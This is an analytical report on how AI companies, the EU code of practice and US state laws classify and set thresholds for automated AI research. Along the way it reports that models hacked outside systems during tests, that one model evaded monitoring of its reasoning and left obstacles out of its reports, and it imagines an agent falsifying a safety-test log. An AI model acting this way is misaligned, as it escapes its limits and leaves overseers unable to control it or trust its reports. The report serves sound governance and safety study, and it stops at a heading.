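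Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it into two levels in March 2025, and reworded it in April and July 2026. The July revision addressed cases where AI keeps progress from slowing. If chip purchases slowed enough to halve the rate of progress, but AI tools restored it, AI would have doubled the rate compared with a world without those tools. Anthropic would still not consider the threshold crossed, because overall progress would be no faster than before. In its list of changes, the company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

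Mowshowitz expects that a company whose model crosses a line in a seemingly harmless way will change the line or find a reason to ignore it. He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, but wants a much higher bar for loosening them when a model is about to cross one. A law would take that decision away from the company, but it would also make mistakes in the wording harder to fix. Anthropic needed two revisions in four months.

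### Lines that trigger too late

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post on an online forum, argues that the Critical threshold is too late, impossible to measure and dependent on OpenAI's own judgement. If "several months" means six and progress runs at exactly five times the 2024 pace, OpenAI would make 30 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before the lagging indicator triggered a halt, which the post rounds to about three years. The post dismisses the leading indicator because a model that already outperforms the best human researchers gives no time to prepare.

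Anthropic's figures support the charge of lateness. Its August report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, describes the most acute danger as an effective scale-up of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. If the ordinary scale-up is ninefold a year, that is roughly three to ten years of ordinary progress in one. OpenAI's fivefold pace falls inside that range, while Anthropic's doubling, which it calls a potential early warning, falls below it.

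The post also contrasts OpenAI's factor of five with Anthropic's factor of two, which is not entirely fair because OpenAI's threshold triggers a halt, while Anthropic's mostly triggers monitoring and review. Requiring stronger evidence for a halt is reasonable. OpenAI's framework also has an earlier threshold, High, by which the company expects to have made significant progress on safety research and security. But the only safeguard it lists for self-improvement at that level is tighter security, which leaves a large gap in safeguards between High and the halt.

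The post points out that OpenAI never defines a generational improvement or says how to compare one release with another. It cites Epoch AI's estimate that training algorithms double in efficiency every 4.5 to 14.3 months, and suggests that even a fivefold acceleration might be within the margin of error. The estimate doesn't support a margin that wide, since its range is only about threefold, although improvements made after the main training run are even harder to measure.

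The charge that OpenAI certifies itself is the easiest to verify. Outside organisations evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but the system card, the company's safety report on the model, listed no outside evaluations for self-improvement. The framework also allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without similar protection. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the competitor and judge that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased.

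As a replacement, the post proposes a halt once AI systems can succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months. An independent body would use METR's measurements to decide when this had happened. This threshold is clearer and would probably be reached earlier, but it is based on performance on well-defined tasks, so it has the same weakness as other capability tests. The post concedes that two months is somewhat arbitrary. One commenter replied that development should stop immediately, and was told that a future threshold would be more politically acceptable. Some researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues doubted that any fixed red line would be enforceable.

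Anthropic's experience in the second half of 2026 shows that even a doubling of research speed can be hard to recognise in time. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE noted that Anthropic had become less confident of this. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that Anthropic called it plausible in the private version of its report that the overall factor exceeded two, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

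In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might soon meet the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argued that it already had. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research.

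If the models of mid-July had already crossed the line, as METR thinks plausible, the announcement came about four months late. At double the usual pace, that is eight months of ordinary progress. The announcement might have come even later if Anthropic's policy had not included the words "or expect". Forecasts give earlier warning, but if crossing the line disadvantaged a company, it would have a reason to forecast slow progress, and a regulator would struggle to prove that the forecast was dishonest.

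Who bears the burden of proof may matter more than the exact threshold. Bot Mutiny gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for METR's estimate of 1.9. Because that range includes 2, neither a regulator trying to prove a doubling nor a company trying to rule one out could do so. Lawmakers who want a speed threshold to work as an early warning should therefore put the burden on the company, as Anthropic did with its biological weapons threshold when it released Claude Opus 4.

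### Attributing the speed-up to AI

Even a perfect measurement of the speed of AI progress would not show how much of it was due to automation, because developers also buy more chips and hire more researchers while they automate, and these can speed up progress too. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration at Anthropic, perhaps about 80%, but thought that other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. It also reported that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what to make of it.

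Small differences in wording could decide whether a rule triggers. At 1.9 times the old rate, if AI accounts for 80% of the increase and the contributions simply add up, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one. A rule that required AI by itself to double progress would be some way from triggering. Anthropic's wording requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of a doubling, so a slightly higher overall rate would be enough to trigger it.

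A company could also obscure how much AI speeds up its research by adding computing power when it introduces better research agents, then attributing the faster progress to the added chips. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest experiments comparing people working alone, AI working alone and the two together on the same research tasks. Such trials could help, but they are expensive, their results depend on which tasks the organisers choose, and a large gain on individual tasks doesn't translate directly into faster progress for a whole company.

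Lawmakers could avoid the problem by regulating any doubling regardless of its cause, including one achieved by hiring, but the rule would no longer be specific to automated AI research. To regulate delegating research to AI, lawmakers don't need to explain a speed-up, and a line based on use, with an exemption for small projects, is the most practical of the four.

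## How AI developers classify it

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon have all set thresholds for automated AI research, but their frameworks classify it differently. A company's classification reflects what the company thinks the danger is, and often determines which safeguards apply.

### Where each company puts it

Until April 2025, OpenAI had a single category called "Model Autonomy". Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework split this into three. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category, which means OpenAI sets thresholds in advance and tests for it before each release the framework covers. The other two became Research Categories, which OpenAI studies but has not given thresholds. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction. The other is autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to survive independently, acquire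 resources and resist being shut down.

OpenAI called self-improvement a "distinct plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable risk". It had in mind a rapid acceleration that would be hard to track, with severe and unpredictable consequences. It used different tests for self-improvement than for the other two risks, whose threat models it considered too immature for tracking.

OpenAI also uses Research Categories for capabilities that pose no direct risk but could undermine the safeguards against the dangers it tracks. This is close to the definition of a risk factor. OpenAI could therefore have classified automated research there, as an amplifier of other risks, but chose not to.

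Under the framework, a capability is High if it significantly increases an existing "risk vector" (a way severe harm can already come about) and Critical if it creates a new one with no ready precedent. In biology, a High model helps a novice make a known pathogen, while a Critical model could help an expert develop a dangerous new one.

Self-improvement doesn't fit this scheme well. At High, OpenAI describes a sign that AI may be starting to speed up its own development, but names no existing danger that gets worse. It names a danger only at Critical, where new capabilities and risks, including risks to human control of the system, could emerge too fast for OpenAI's oversight to identify and contain. High is in effect a deadline for the safety and security work that Critical will require.

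OpenAI has kept this classification. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to address legal requirements in California and the European Union, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. In August it began another rewrite after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal cyber tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In November it was still rating models separately for self-improvement.

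Google, by contrast, now recognises two broad kinds of risk in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. The first is misuse, which covers weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The second combines machine-learning research with misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. Google calls research capabilities a "substantial cross-cutting risk factor" because they could reduce society's ability to manage all kinds of AI risk.

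Google's second group has two tiers. A model reaches the lower tier when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. The upper tier has two thresholds for research, where Google thinks the harm from misalignment, misuse or wider social disruption could become severe.

Google assesses a model's research ability together with its ability to evade oversight. This suits the risks of delegating research to AI agents, which Clymer and colleagues separated from the risks of speed. OpenAI's self-improvement category is mostly about speed. OpenAI studies a model's ability to sabotage safeguards in a separate Research Category, and it ties its explicit requirement for protection against misaligned models in large-scale internal use to High cyber capabilities. It does propose a report on misalignment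 safeguards for models rated High in any tracked category, which partly closes this gap.

Anthropic lists AI research among several fields whose automation could upset international security. On this reasoning, the danger is very fast progress in a sensitive field such as AI. An earlier version of its policy tied the threshold more closely to misalignment. Anthropic (2026) explained in February that crossing the threshold would have required the company to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and show how it had reduced them.

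Amazon comes closest to the amplifier view. It names automated AI research as one of its three thresholds, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, but defines the harm as faster development of weapons and cyber capabilities. A company can therefore regard automated research purely as an amplifier and still give it a threshold.

The other large American developers gave automated AI research less prominence in the frameworks they published in 2025. Microsoft included it under advanced autonomy, much as OpenAI had before the split. Meta's framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and xAI's covered malicious use and loss of control. Neither had a separate threshold for AI research. OpenAI says it based its criteria for choosing categories partly on Meta's framework, but the two companies chose different categories.

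### Applying the entry criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Automated AI research clearly meets some of these criteria but meets others only if they are interpreted loosely.

To meet OpenAI's "plausible" criterion, a capability must have an identifiable causal pathway to severe harm. For biological weapons, OpenAI tests five stages of that pathway, from the initial idea to the release of the agent. For self-improvement, it describes the first stages, in which research accelerates and oversight falls behind, but leaves the last stage open by calling the consequences "hard to predict", which is an awkward basis for a causal pathway. Automated research does meet the criterion if the last stage is a biological attack or an AI system that escapes control. If it is a biological attack,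 though, automated research qualifies because of a danger that OpenAI already tracks elsewhere.

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and it requires a plausible threat model "within the capability area". An epidemic caused with the help of a successor model would be severe enough, but it belongs to the biological category. Loss of control is a stronger reason to track self-improvement separately, because OpenAI has no other tracked category devoted to it and describes self-improvement as a possible source of new challenges for human control of AI.

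The **net new** criterion requires that the outcome was out of reach with the tools of 2021, given its scale, its cost and who could bring it about. This is the easiest criterion for automated research to meet. It also partly answers the example of the developer that doubles its pace by hiring, because if AI labour is much cheaper, a company could not have bought the same acceleration with salaries at a similar cost. However, this argument works only if the acceleration itself counts as the outcome. If the outcome is an attack with a known pathogen, automated research may change only when the attack happens.

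**Measurable.** OpenAI's tests must closely track the potential for severe harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes five tests of research skill:

- finding 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to resolve
- writing fast, low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware
- speeding up the training of a small language model
- improving an existing model's score on a benchmark within five hours
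- competing in data-science contests

OpenAI moved away from two older tests because models were scoring close to the maximum on one, and the other included problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions.

These tests are good at measuring whether a model is useful to researchers, but they are much less informative about the harm OpenAI describes because none of them measures whether human oversight would keep up. OpenAI also acknowledges that success at training a small model doesn't show that a model can design and run a frontier training run. In biology, the step from troubleshooting laboratory work to making a pathogen is shorter.

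The harm must be **instantaneous or irremediable**, meaning that it is felt at once or cannot be remedied. An acceleration isn't instantaneous, and one of OpenAI's indicators for Critical requires it to be sustainable for several months. During those months the company could switch off the research agents, unless somebody had stolen the model or it had escaped. Even after a successful shutdown, researchers would still know about any dangerous discovery. OpenAI's word "potentially" is therefore appropriate. Whether the harm can be undone depends on how soon people notice the acceleration and whether they are willing to stop it.

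The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses four criteria: marginal risk, severity, credibility, and velocity and irreversibility. Automated research has a stronger case under these criteria. Marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what already exists, is a matter of degree, so it can apply to a technology that speeds up work people already do. Velocity also strengthens the case, because the main worry about rapid AI progress is a lack of time to respond.

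Whether automated AI research meets the Forum's severity criterion again depends on whether to count deaths that happen through another domain. Whether it meets the credibility criterion depends on how likely a large acceleration is, which researchers dispute. The Forum does not list measurability as a separate criterion, though it is the one that automated research has most trouble meeting. A legislator who used the Forum's criteria could therefore admit the category even if nobody knew how to write a test for it.

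OpenAI has used its criteria to exclude other dangers. It dropped persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the Research Categories, partly because nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons without access to classified information. An AI company can study automated research in-house, using its own staff and records. Google may use its own rate of progress as evidence, because it doesn't expect outsiders to put significantly more effort into automating AI research than it does. A company can't assess the risk of biological weapons this way, because its employees' work doesn't show what terrorists could do with a model.

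### What the thresholds trigger

| Threshold | Main consequence | Effect on further development |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Tighter security | May continue with the security in place |
| OpenAI, Critical | A halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Stops temporarily |
| Google, substantial acceleration | Security level 3, plus a risk review before external release or high-risk internal use | May continue with adequate security |
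| Google, full automation of a research team's work | Security level 4, plus the same review | May continue with adequate security |
| Anthropic's threshold | Largely existing safeguards, applied to a higher standard | No automatic stop |

One test of whether a category is separate is whether reaching it obliges a company to do anything that no other category requires. OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement fails this test. It requires the same security standard as High biological and cyber capabilities, which also require safeguards against misuse. The Critical level comes closer to passing, because it could halt development of a model that had passed every weapons test. But the halt is the same in all three categories, and OpenAI has not worked out a remedy specific to self-improvement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis of the 2025 version, notes that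 the company had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities in general.

Google recommends stronger security for automated AI research than for help with biological weapons, even though it classifies the research as a risk factor. It recommends security level "2+" for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, which is meant to protect them from insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state groups. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that could do the work of any Google team improving AI at roughly the same cost. Google's reason is that a thief with enough computing power could use such a model to build others far more capable than those at any of its other thresholds. Ord's observation that a risk factor can matter more than a hazard applies here.

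These recommendations have large exceptions. Google thinks level 4 would be useful only if the whole industry adopted it, and it may accept weaker security that it judges adequate, for example because competitors protect similar models no better. The review before high-risk internal use is a firmer commitment. It is particularly relevant to automated research because Google requires misuse safeguards only when it releases a model outside the company, so they would not cover a model used only internally to train its successor.

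Even perfect security would mainly prevent theft, such as a hostile state copying a research model. The model's developer could still use it to improve AI as fast as its computers allowed. Of the thresholds in the table, only OpenAI's Critical level automatically interrupts that work, and OpenAI's experience with its Critical level for cybersecurity gives some idea of how long an interruption might last.

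eWeek reported that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, after preliminary evidence on 7 August about Astra's cyber capabilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold, and released it two days later.

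By then OpenAI had encrypted saved versions of the model, begun monitoring all its tool use for signs of misalignment, and introduced alignment tests that a model had to pass before staff could use it. OpenAI had also paused any noncompliant work until it complied. Less than four weeks passed between the first evidence and the public release.

That speed is defensible for cybersecurity, where monitoring and access controls directly address the harm. If a model reached Critical for self-improvement, the same measures would make theft and sabotage less likely but would not give regulators or safety researchers more time to understand its successors. OpenAI lifts the halt once it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. Unless those safeguards limited the pace of research, the acceleration that caused the halt could resume.

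### Ratings in late 2026

OpenAI judged in September that GPT-6 Astra had not reached High for self-improvement. The model scored 78.05% on the debugging test, or 32 of the 41 bugs, below the score OpenAI treats as an indication of High. Two smaller models released later that month, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, did not reach High either. By then, OpenAI's research agents were already doing several workdays of work for each human workday. The two findings are compatible, because a large amount of agent activity need not add as much as giving every researcher a mid-career engineer. But a company can look very different depending on whether it is judged by test scores or by use.

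That rating described OpenAI's best public model for about eleven weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Astra is the first model OpenAI has released externally that meets the High threshold for self-improvement, while Sol remains below it. Both models are rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

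The effect of the new rating is unclear. Astra's predecessor was already rated Critical for cybersecurity, which requires more than the tighter security that comes with a High rating for self-improvement. OpenAI increased monitoring and checked the model's alignment. Mowshowitz credits it for admitting that the threshold had been reached, but doubts the measures would be enough when they are most needed. He also notes that the new Astra was better than the old one at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests, and more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, which is worrying in a research assistant.

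The clearest effect of a standalone category was on disclosure. OpenAI's September card covered threat models only for biological and chemical weapons and for cybersecurity, while its November card has a section on threat modelling for self-improvement. So a separate category can make a company explain its reasoning even when the category adds few safeguards.

Anthropic had trouble with its ratings much earlier. In February, it judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below the threshold then in force, but acknowledged that such judgements were becoming harder and more subjective than it would have liked. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold. It had promised to do this for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

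Anthropic's November announcement that it had met its current threshold applied to its research as a whole, not to any single model. OpenAI rates each model separately, so it can rate one High and another below that. Google uses both approaches, with one threshold for what a model can do and another for how much AI has already accelerated progress.

Lawmakers who adopted the category would have to choose between these approaches. Weapons thresholds naturally apply to a single model, because that is what a criminal would misuse, but research speed depends on a company's computing power, staff and all the models it runs together. A rule that rated only individual models could miss an acceleration produced by several models, each below the threshold.

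## How governments and scientific bodies classify it

None of the three American states that regulate frontier AI developers names automated AI research as a catastrophic risk. The European Union's code of practice mentions it twice, once as a capability that can give rise to risks and once as a way people could lose control of AI. The texts that treat it as a danger in its own right come from scientists and have no legal force.

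Like OpenAI, the EU code and the state laws start from individual models, so they are poorly suited to an acceleration that several models produce together.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. The code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to its stated objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the institute also republishes, addresses severe dangers. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the obligations the chapter covers.

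Automated AI research appears in the definition of one of the four "systemic risks" that every signatory must assess, but it is not itself one of the four. The chapter defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists several possible origins, including deception, self-improvement and "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems". A signatory that assessed loss of control without examining its own research agents would therefore have trouble defending the assessment. But the phrase covers only research that AI does autonomously, and only the danger that people lose control. It would not cover a company that kept control of its agents but advanced too fast for vaccine makers or regulators to keep up.

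The other mention is in an appendix that lists 14 model capabilities as potential sources of systemic risk, including the ability to automate AI research and development. The list also includes self-replication and self-improvement, as well as the ability to process images and sound. Many harmless models can process images, so being listed doesn't mean a capability is dangerous. The chapter defines a source in nearly the same way as ISO defines a risk source. Chin describes such capabilities as precursors to risks.

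Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four, and a signatory could decide that very rapid AI progress is one. It fits some of the chapter's criteria well. A risk is more likely to count as systemic if it can outpace safeguards, trigger other systemic risks or cause changes that are hard to reverse. A risk that amplifies other dangers can therefore be systemic itself. However, these characteristics only strengthen the case. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer to the businesses that build on it. This is harder to show when a model mainly affects research inside one company. Two signatories could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence in good faith.

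The chapter's most specific duty on automated research is disclosure. Before putting a model on the EU market, a signatory must tell the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these companies, how it has used the model and how it expects to use it. This includes any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. The signatory must also reassess its safety framework if a material change in how it develops models could foreseeably make the risks unacceptable. Handing most of the research to AI agents would surely be a material change.

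Chan, Winter and colleagues object that current mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI in companies' internal research or don't specify which indicators to report. The code has the second problem, because signatories must describe their use of a model in developing other models, but no provision on that description requires them to report what share of the work the model does or how much faster the research has become.

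### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. Most of its duties depend on its definition of catastrophic risk, which an online archive of AI legislation reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must come from something the developer does with a frontier model, whether building, storing, using or releasing it. The model must also be likely to play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

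- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The Act's definition of catastrophic risk does not list automated AI research. An earlier version of the bill also defined "dangerous capabilities", but legislators merged that definition into the one for catastrophic risk, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The Act therefore has no separate list of capabilities, like the EU's, that could have included research automation. The closest item in the definition is evading control, which would cover a research agent that escaped and caused a disaster, but not one that followed instructions and worked very fast.

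Adding automated research as a fourth item would achieve little, because the definition would still require mass casualties or enormous damage from a single incident. An acceleration of research takes months and does most of its harm through later models. To cover it, a legislature would have to change the single-incident requirement as well as the list.

California's present wording may already treat automated research as a risk factor, though indirectly. The definition refers to "a frontier model" twice, first as the model that the developer builds or uses and then as the model involved in the incident, and it doesn't expressly require them to be the same. Suppose a company uses one model to build another, and the second helps someone release a pathogen that kills people. The company's use of the first model arguably contributed to those deaths. The company could reply that the connection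 was too remote to be foreseeable or material, especially if it had tested the second model carefully.

A company's own risk categories could matter more than this argument. SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it, so a threshold for automated research in that framework might become enforceable. But the framework only has to cover catastrophic risks as the Act defines them. OpenAI already publishes a separate framework for its legal obligations, and any company could put its commitments on research automation in a document the Act doesn't cover.

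New York's version is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the entire original text. Its definition of catastrophic risk, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is the same as California's and does not mention automated research either.

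The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's cap is $1 million per violation. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California.

In July 2026 Illinois became the third state with such a law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its definition of catastrophic risk as virtually identical to those in the other two. The Illinois and New York laws both apply from 1 January 2027. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit of each large developer's compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit might cover a developer's promises about automated research if they were part of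 the framework it had to follow, but Illinois does not require developers to make such promises.

California's routine reviews are unlikely to change the list of harms because they don't cover the definition of catastrophic risk. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. In New York, the office that administers the law can recommend changes to any part of it in annual reports starting in 2028. Companies may press for changes sooner. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, after its models escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

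The review of the definition of a frontier model could still matter a great deal for automated research. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. In Anthropic's example of an ordinary year, algorithms become three times as efficient. A model that needs 2 × 10^26 operations today would then need about 7 × 10^25 a year later and fall outside the Act. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, it would need only about 2 × 10^25. The largest developers would probably stay above the threshold because they keep buying chips. But under the current definition, smaller developers could match today's best models without having to follow the law.

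The EU's threshold is lower. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 operations, so it would still cover both of these models. The code's drafters worried that the threshold would cover too many models. They cited estimates that hundreds would exceed it within a few years, and suggested that the European Commission consider thresholds based on capabilities as well as computing power.

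### The Shanghai framework and the Beijing statement

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists "uncontrolled autonomous AI R&D" as one of seven separate risk areas. The others are cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. The laboratory assigns each model a green, yellow or red zone in every area except collusion. Developers can release green-zone models as usual, but yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards and controlled release. For red-zone models, developers should suspend development, deployment or both until they have reduced the risk.

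The laboratory tested 18 models, and none crossed the yellow line for uncontrolled AI research. The experiment tested whether models secretly pursue another goal while appearing to pursue the one their developers set. It did not measure research ability, so a model could double the pace of AI research and stay in the green zone as long as it showed no sign of a hidden goal.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the assessment in February and kept the category. They added tests for "misevolution", in which an agent picks up unsafe shortcuts as it accumulates memories, or builds and reuses faulty tools. Explicit safety reminders gave only superficial protection. The team also studied agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that taking part might not make the agents less safe.

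These tests come closer to AI changing AI, because the agent's earlier work alters its later behavior. But the agent doesn't train a new model, and the tests don't measure how fast AI improves. The laboratory's category is named as a separate hazard, but its tests mostly concern loss of control. Anyone who cites it as support for a standalone category should say whether they mean the name or the tests.

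In 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, issued a statement in Beijing. Field and colleagues quote its rule as "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". An AI company's research agents usually work on a successor rather than on themselves, so a model could help design a far more capable one without breaking this rule. Clymer and colleagues restate the rule so that it also covers improving other AI systems.

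Clymer and colleagues add that it is unclear what should count as approval. An executive could approve a year of automated research in a single email under a loose reading, while a strict reading would require a person to approve every change and put companies that already let agents carry out long tasks under high-level supervision in violation. Requiring approval also doesn't in itself limit the speed of research, which can go as fast as the computers allow if people sign off each step quickly enough. The red line therefore addresses the risks of handing research to AI agents much better than it addresses adaptation lag.

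### Four placements

The table sorts these texts by where they place automated research. The EU code appears twice because it uses two placements at once.

| Placement | Text | How automated research appears | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own hazard | Shanghai framework | One of seven risk areas, tested through hidden goals and unsafe agent behaviour | None |
| Own hazard | Beijing statement | A red line against self-improvement without human approval | None |
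| Part of loss of control | EU code | One possible origin of a risk that signatories must assess | Voluntary code under a binding law |
| Source or capability | EU code | One of 14 listed model capabilities | Voluntary code under a binding law |
| Absent | California, SB 53 | Reachable only through a listed harm, such as a model evading control | Binding |
| Absent | New York, RAISE Act | As in California | Binding from January 2027 |
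| Absent | Illinois law | As in California | Binding from January 2027 |

The texts that name automated research most prominently have the least legal force. One likely reason is that scientists can condemn uncontrolled self-improvement without explaining how an inspector would recognise it, while lawmakers setting million-dollar penalties need terms a court can apply. This doesn't show that lawmakers considered including automated research and decided against it. California's legislature wrote its definition in 2025, when the companies were reporting much less automation.

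The EU code best illustrates what a full listing would change. For each of the four specified risks, signatories must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that their model has not yet reached, and describe the safeguards they would need at each tier. If the EU made automated research the fifth specified risk, every signatory would have to define such tiers for it. At present, signatories need a criterion for automated research only if they identify it as an additional risk, and they can use something other than capability tiers if tiers are unsuitable.

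Because automated research counts as part of loss of control, signatories must assess it but don't have to set a separate threshold for it. A signatory could define its tiers entirely by a model's ability to evade monitoring, and a model might then become much better at research but stay in the same tier. Being on the list of capabilities has a weaker effect. A signatory must consider a listed capability when identifying a model's risks, but doesn't have to do anything further unless it finds one.

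If a law doesn't mention automated research, it covers such work only through a link to a harm it lists. A California official worried about the pace of a company's research would have to explain how that pace could foreseeably contribute to a particular kind of disaster. That may be possible for loss of control, but it would be very hard for a general shortage of time to prepare.

### One company under SB 53 and the EU code

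Suppose a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sells it in California and Europe. The company has signed the code, and both SB 53 and the EU's rules apply. The model stays below every weapons and cyber threshold, but research agents based on it double the pace of AI research inside the company.

Under SB 53, the doubling does not automatically trigger any duty. The company's framework must describe how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. If the company reasonably concludes that the faster research creates no material risk of a listed incident, it can continue at the new pace and might never mention the doubling in its summaries.

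Under the EU code, the company must tell the AI Office that it uses the model to develop other models. It must assess loss of control and include a safety margin that allows for, among other things, capability improvements after the assessment. It may continue to develop and use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, using criteria that it writes itself but has to justify to the AI Office. Because the company writes the criteria, the code may not be much stricter than California's law in practice, though it could in principle stop the research.

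If one of the research agents falsified a log so that a failed safety test appeared to have passed, this could be a critical safety incident in California even though nobody had been hurt. The Act covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and it must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The company would have to decide whether the falsified log makes a disaster with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage materially more likely. If so, the company has 15 days to report the incident, but otherwise the state may never learn of it.

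In Europe, the falsified log would be evidence about loss of control, because the chapter also lists the ability to evade human oversight as a source of risk. If the incident suggested that the risk was no longer acceptable, the company would have to add safeguards and repeat its assessment before proceeding. When the agent is doing AI research, its false result could influence the design of the next model. The chapter's definition of loss of control covers this possibility, but California's does not mention it.

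Finally, the faster research produces, in two years instead of four, a successor that can help a novice make a biological weapon. Both sets of rules apply to the successor as to any other model. California requires the company to publish a summary of its risk assessment by the time it releases the model. Under the EU code, the company may not release the model until it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Neither set of rules counts the earlier arrival against the company, and neither would treat the company differently if it had sped up its research by hiring more people.

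The EU code does, however, give the government a way to learn about those two years in advance. For each risk with capability tiers, a signatory must estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. When the company's research doubles in speed, its honest estimate for the biological tier should drop from four years to two. The company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of each updated framework within five business days of confirming it. A health ministry that learned of the new date could start building vaccine capacity earlier, even though the code has no separate category for automated research.

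This warning depends on the company's own forecast, which can be a broad range of dates and might not be revised promptly. Signatories have to reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think they are no longer adequate. If research were moving at twice the usual speed, a year-old forecast would be out of date by two years of ordinary progress. SB 53 does not require a forecast.

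## Whether automation would speed up AI progress

The speed-based case for a separate category depends on automation making AI progress much faster. Some acceleration has probably happened already, since METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of improvement had roughly doubled. The stronger claim is that each improvement in AI would bring the next one sooner, until years of progress took months or weeks. Better tools can double the pace of research once without causing this continuing acceleration.

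### The feedback loop

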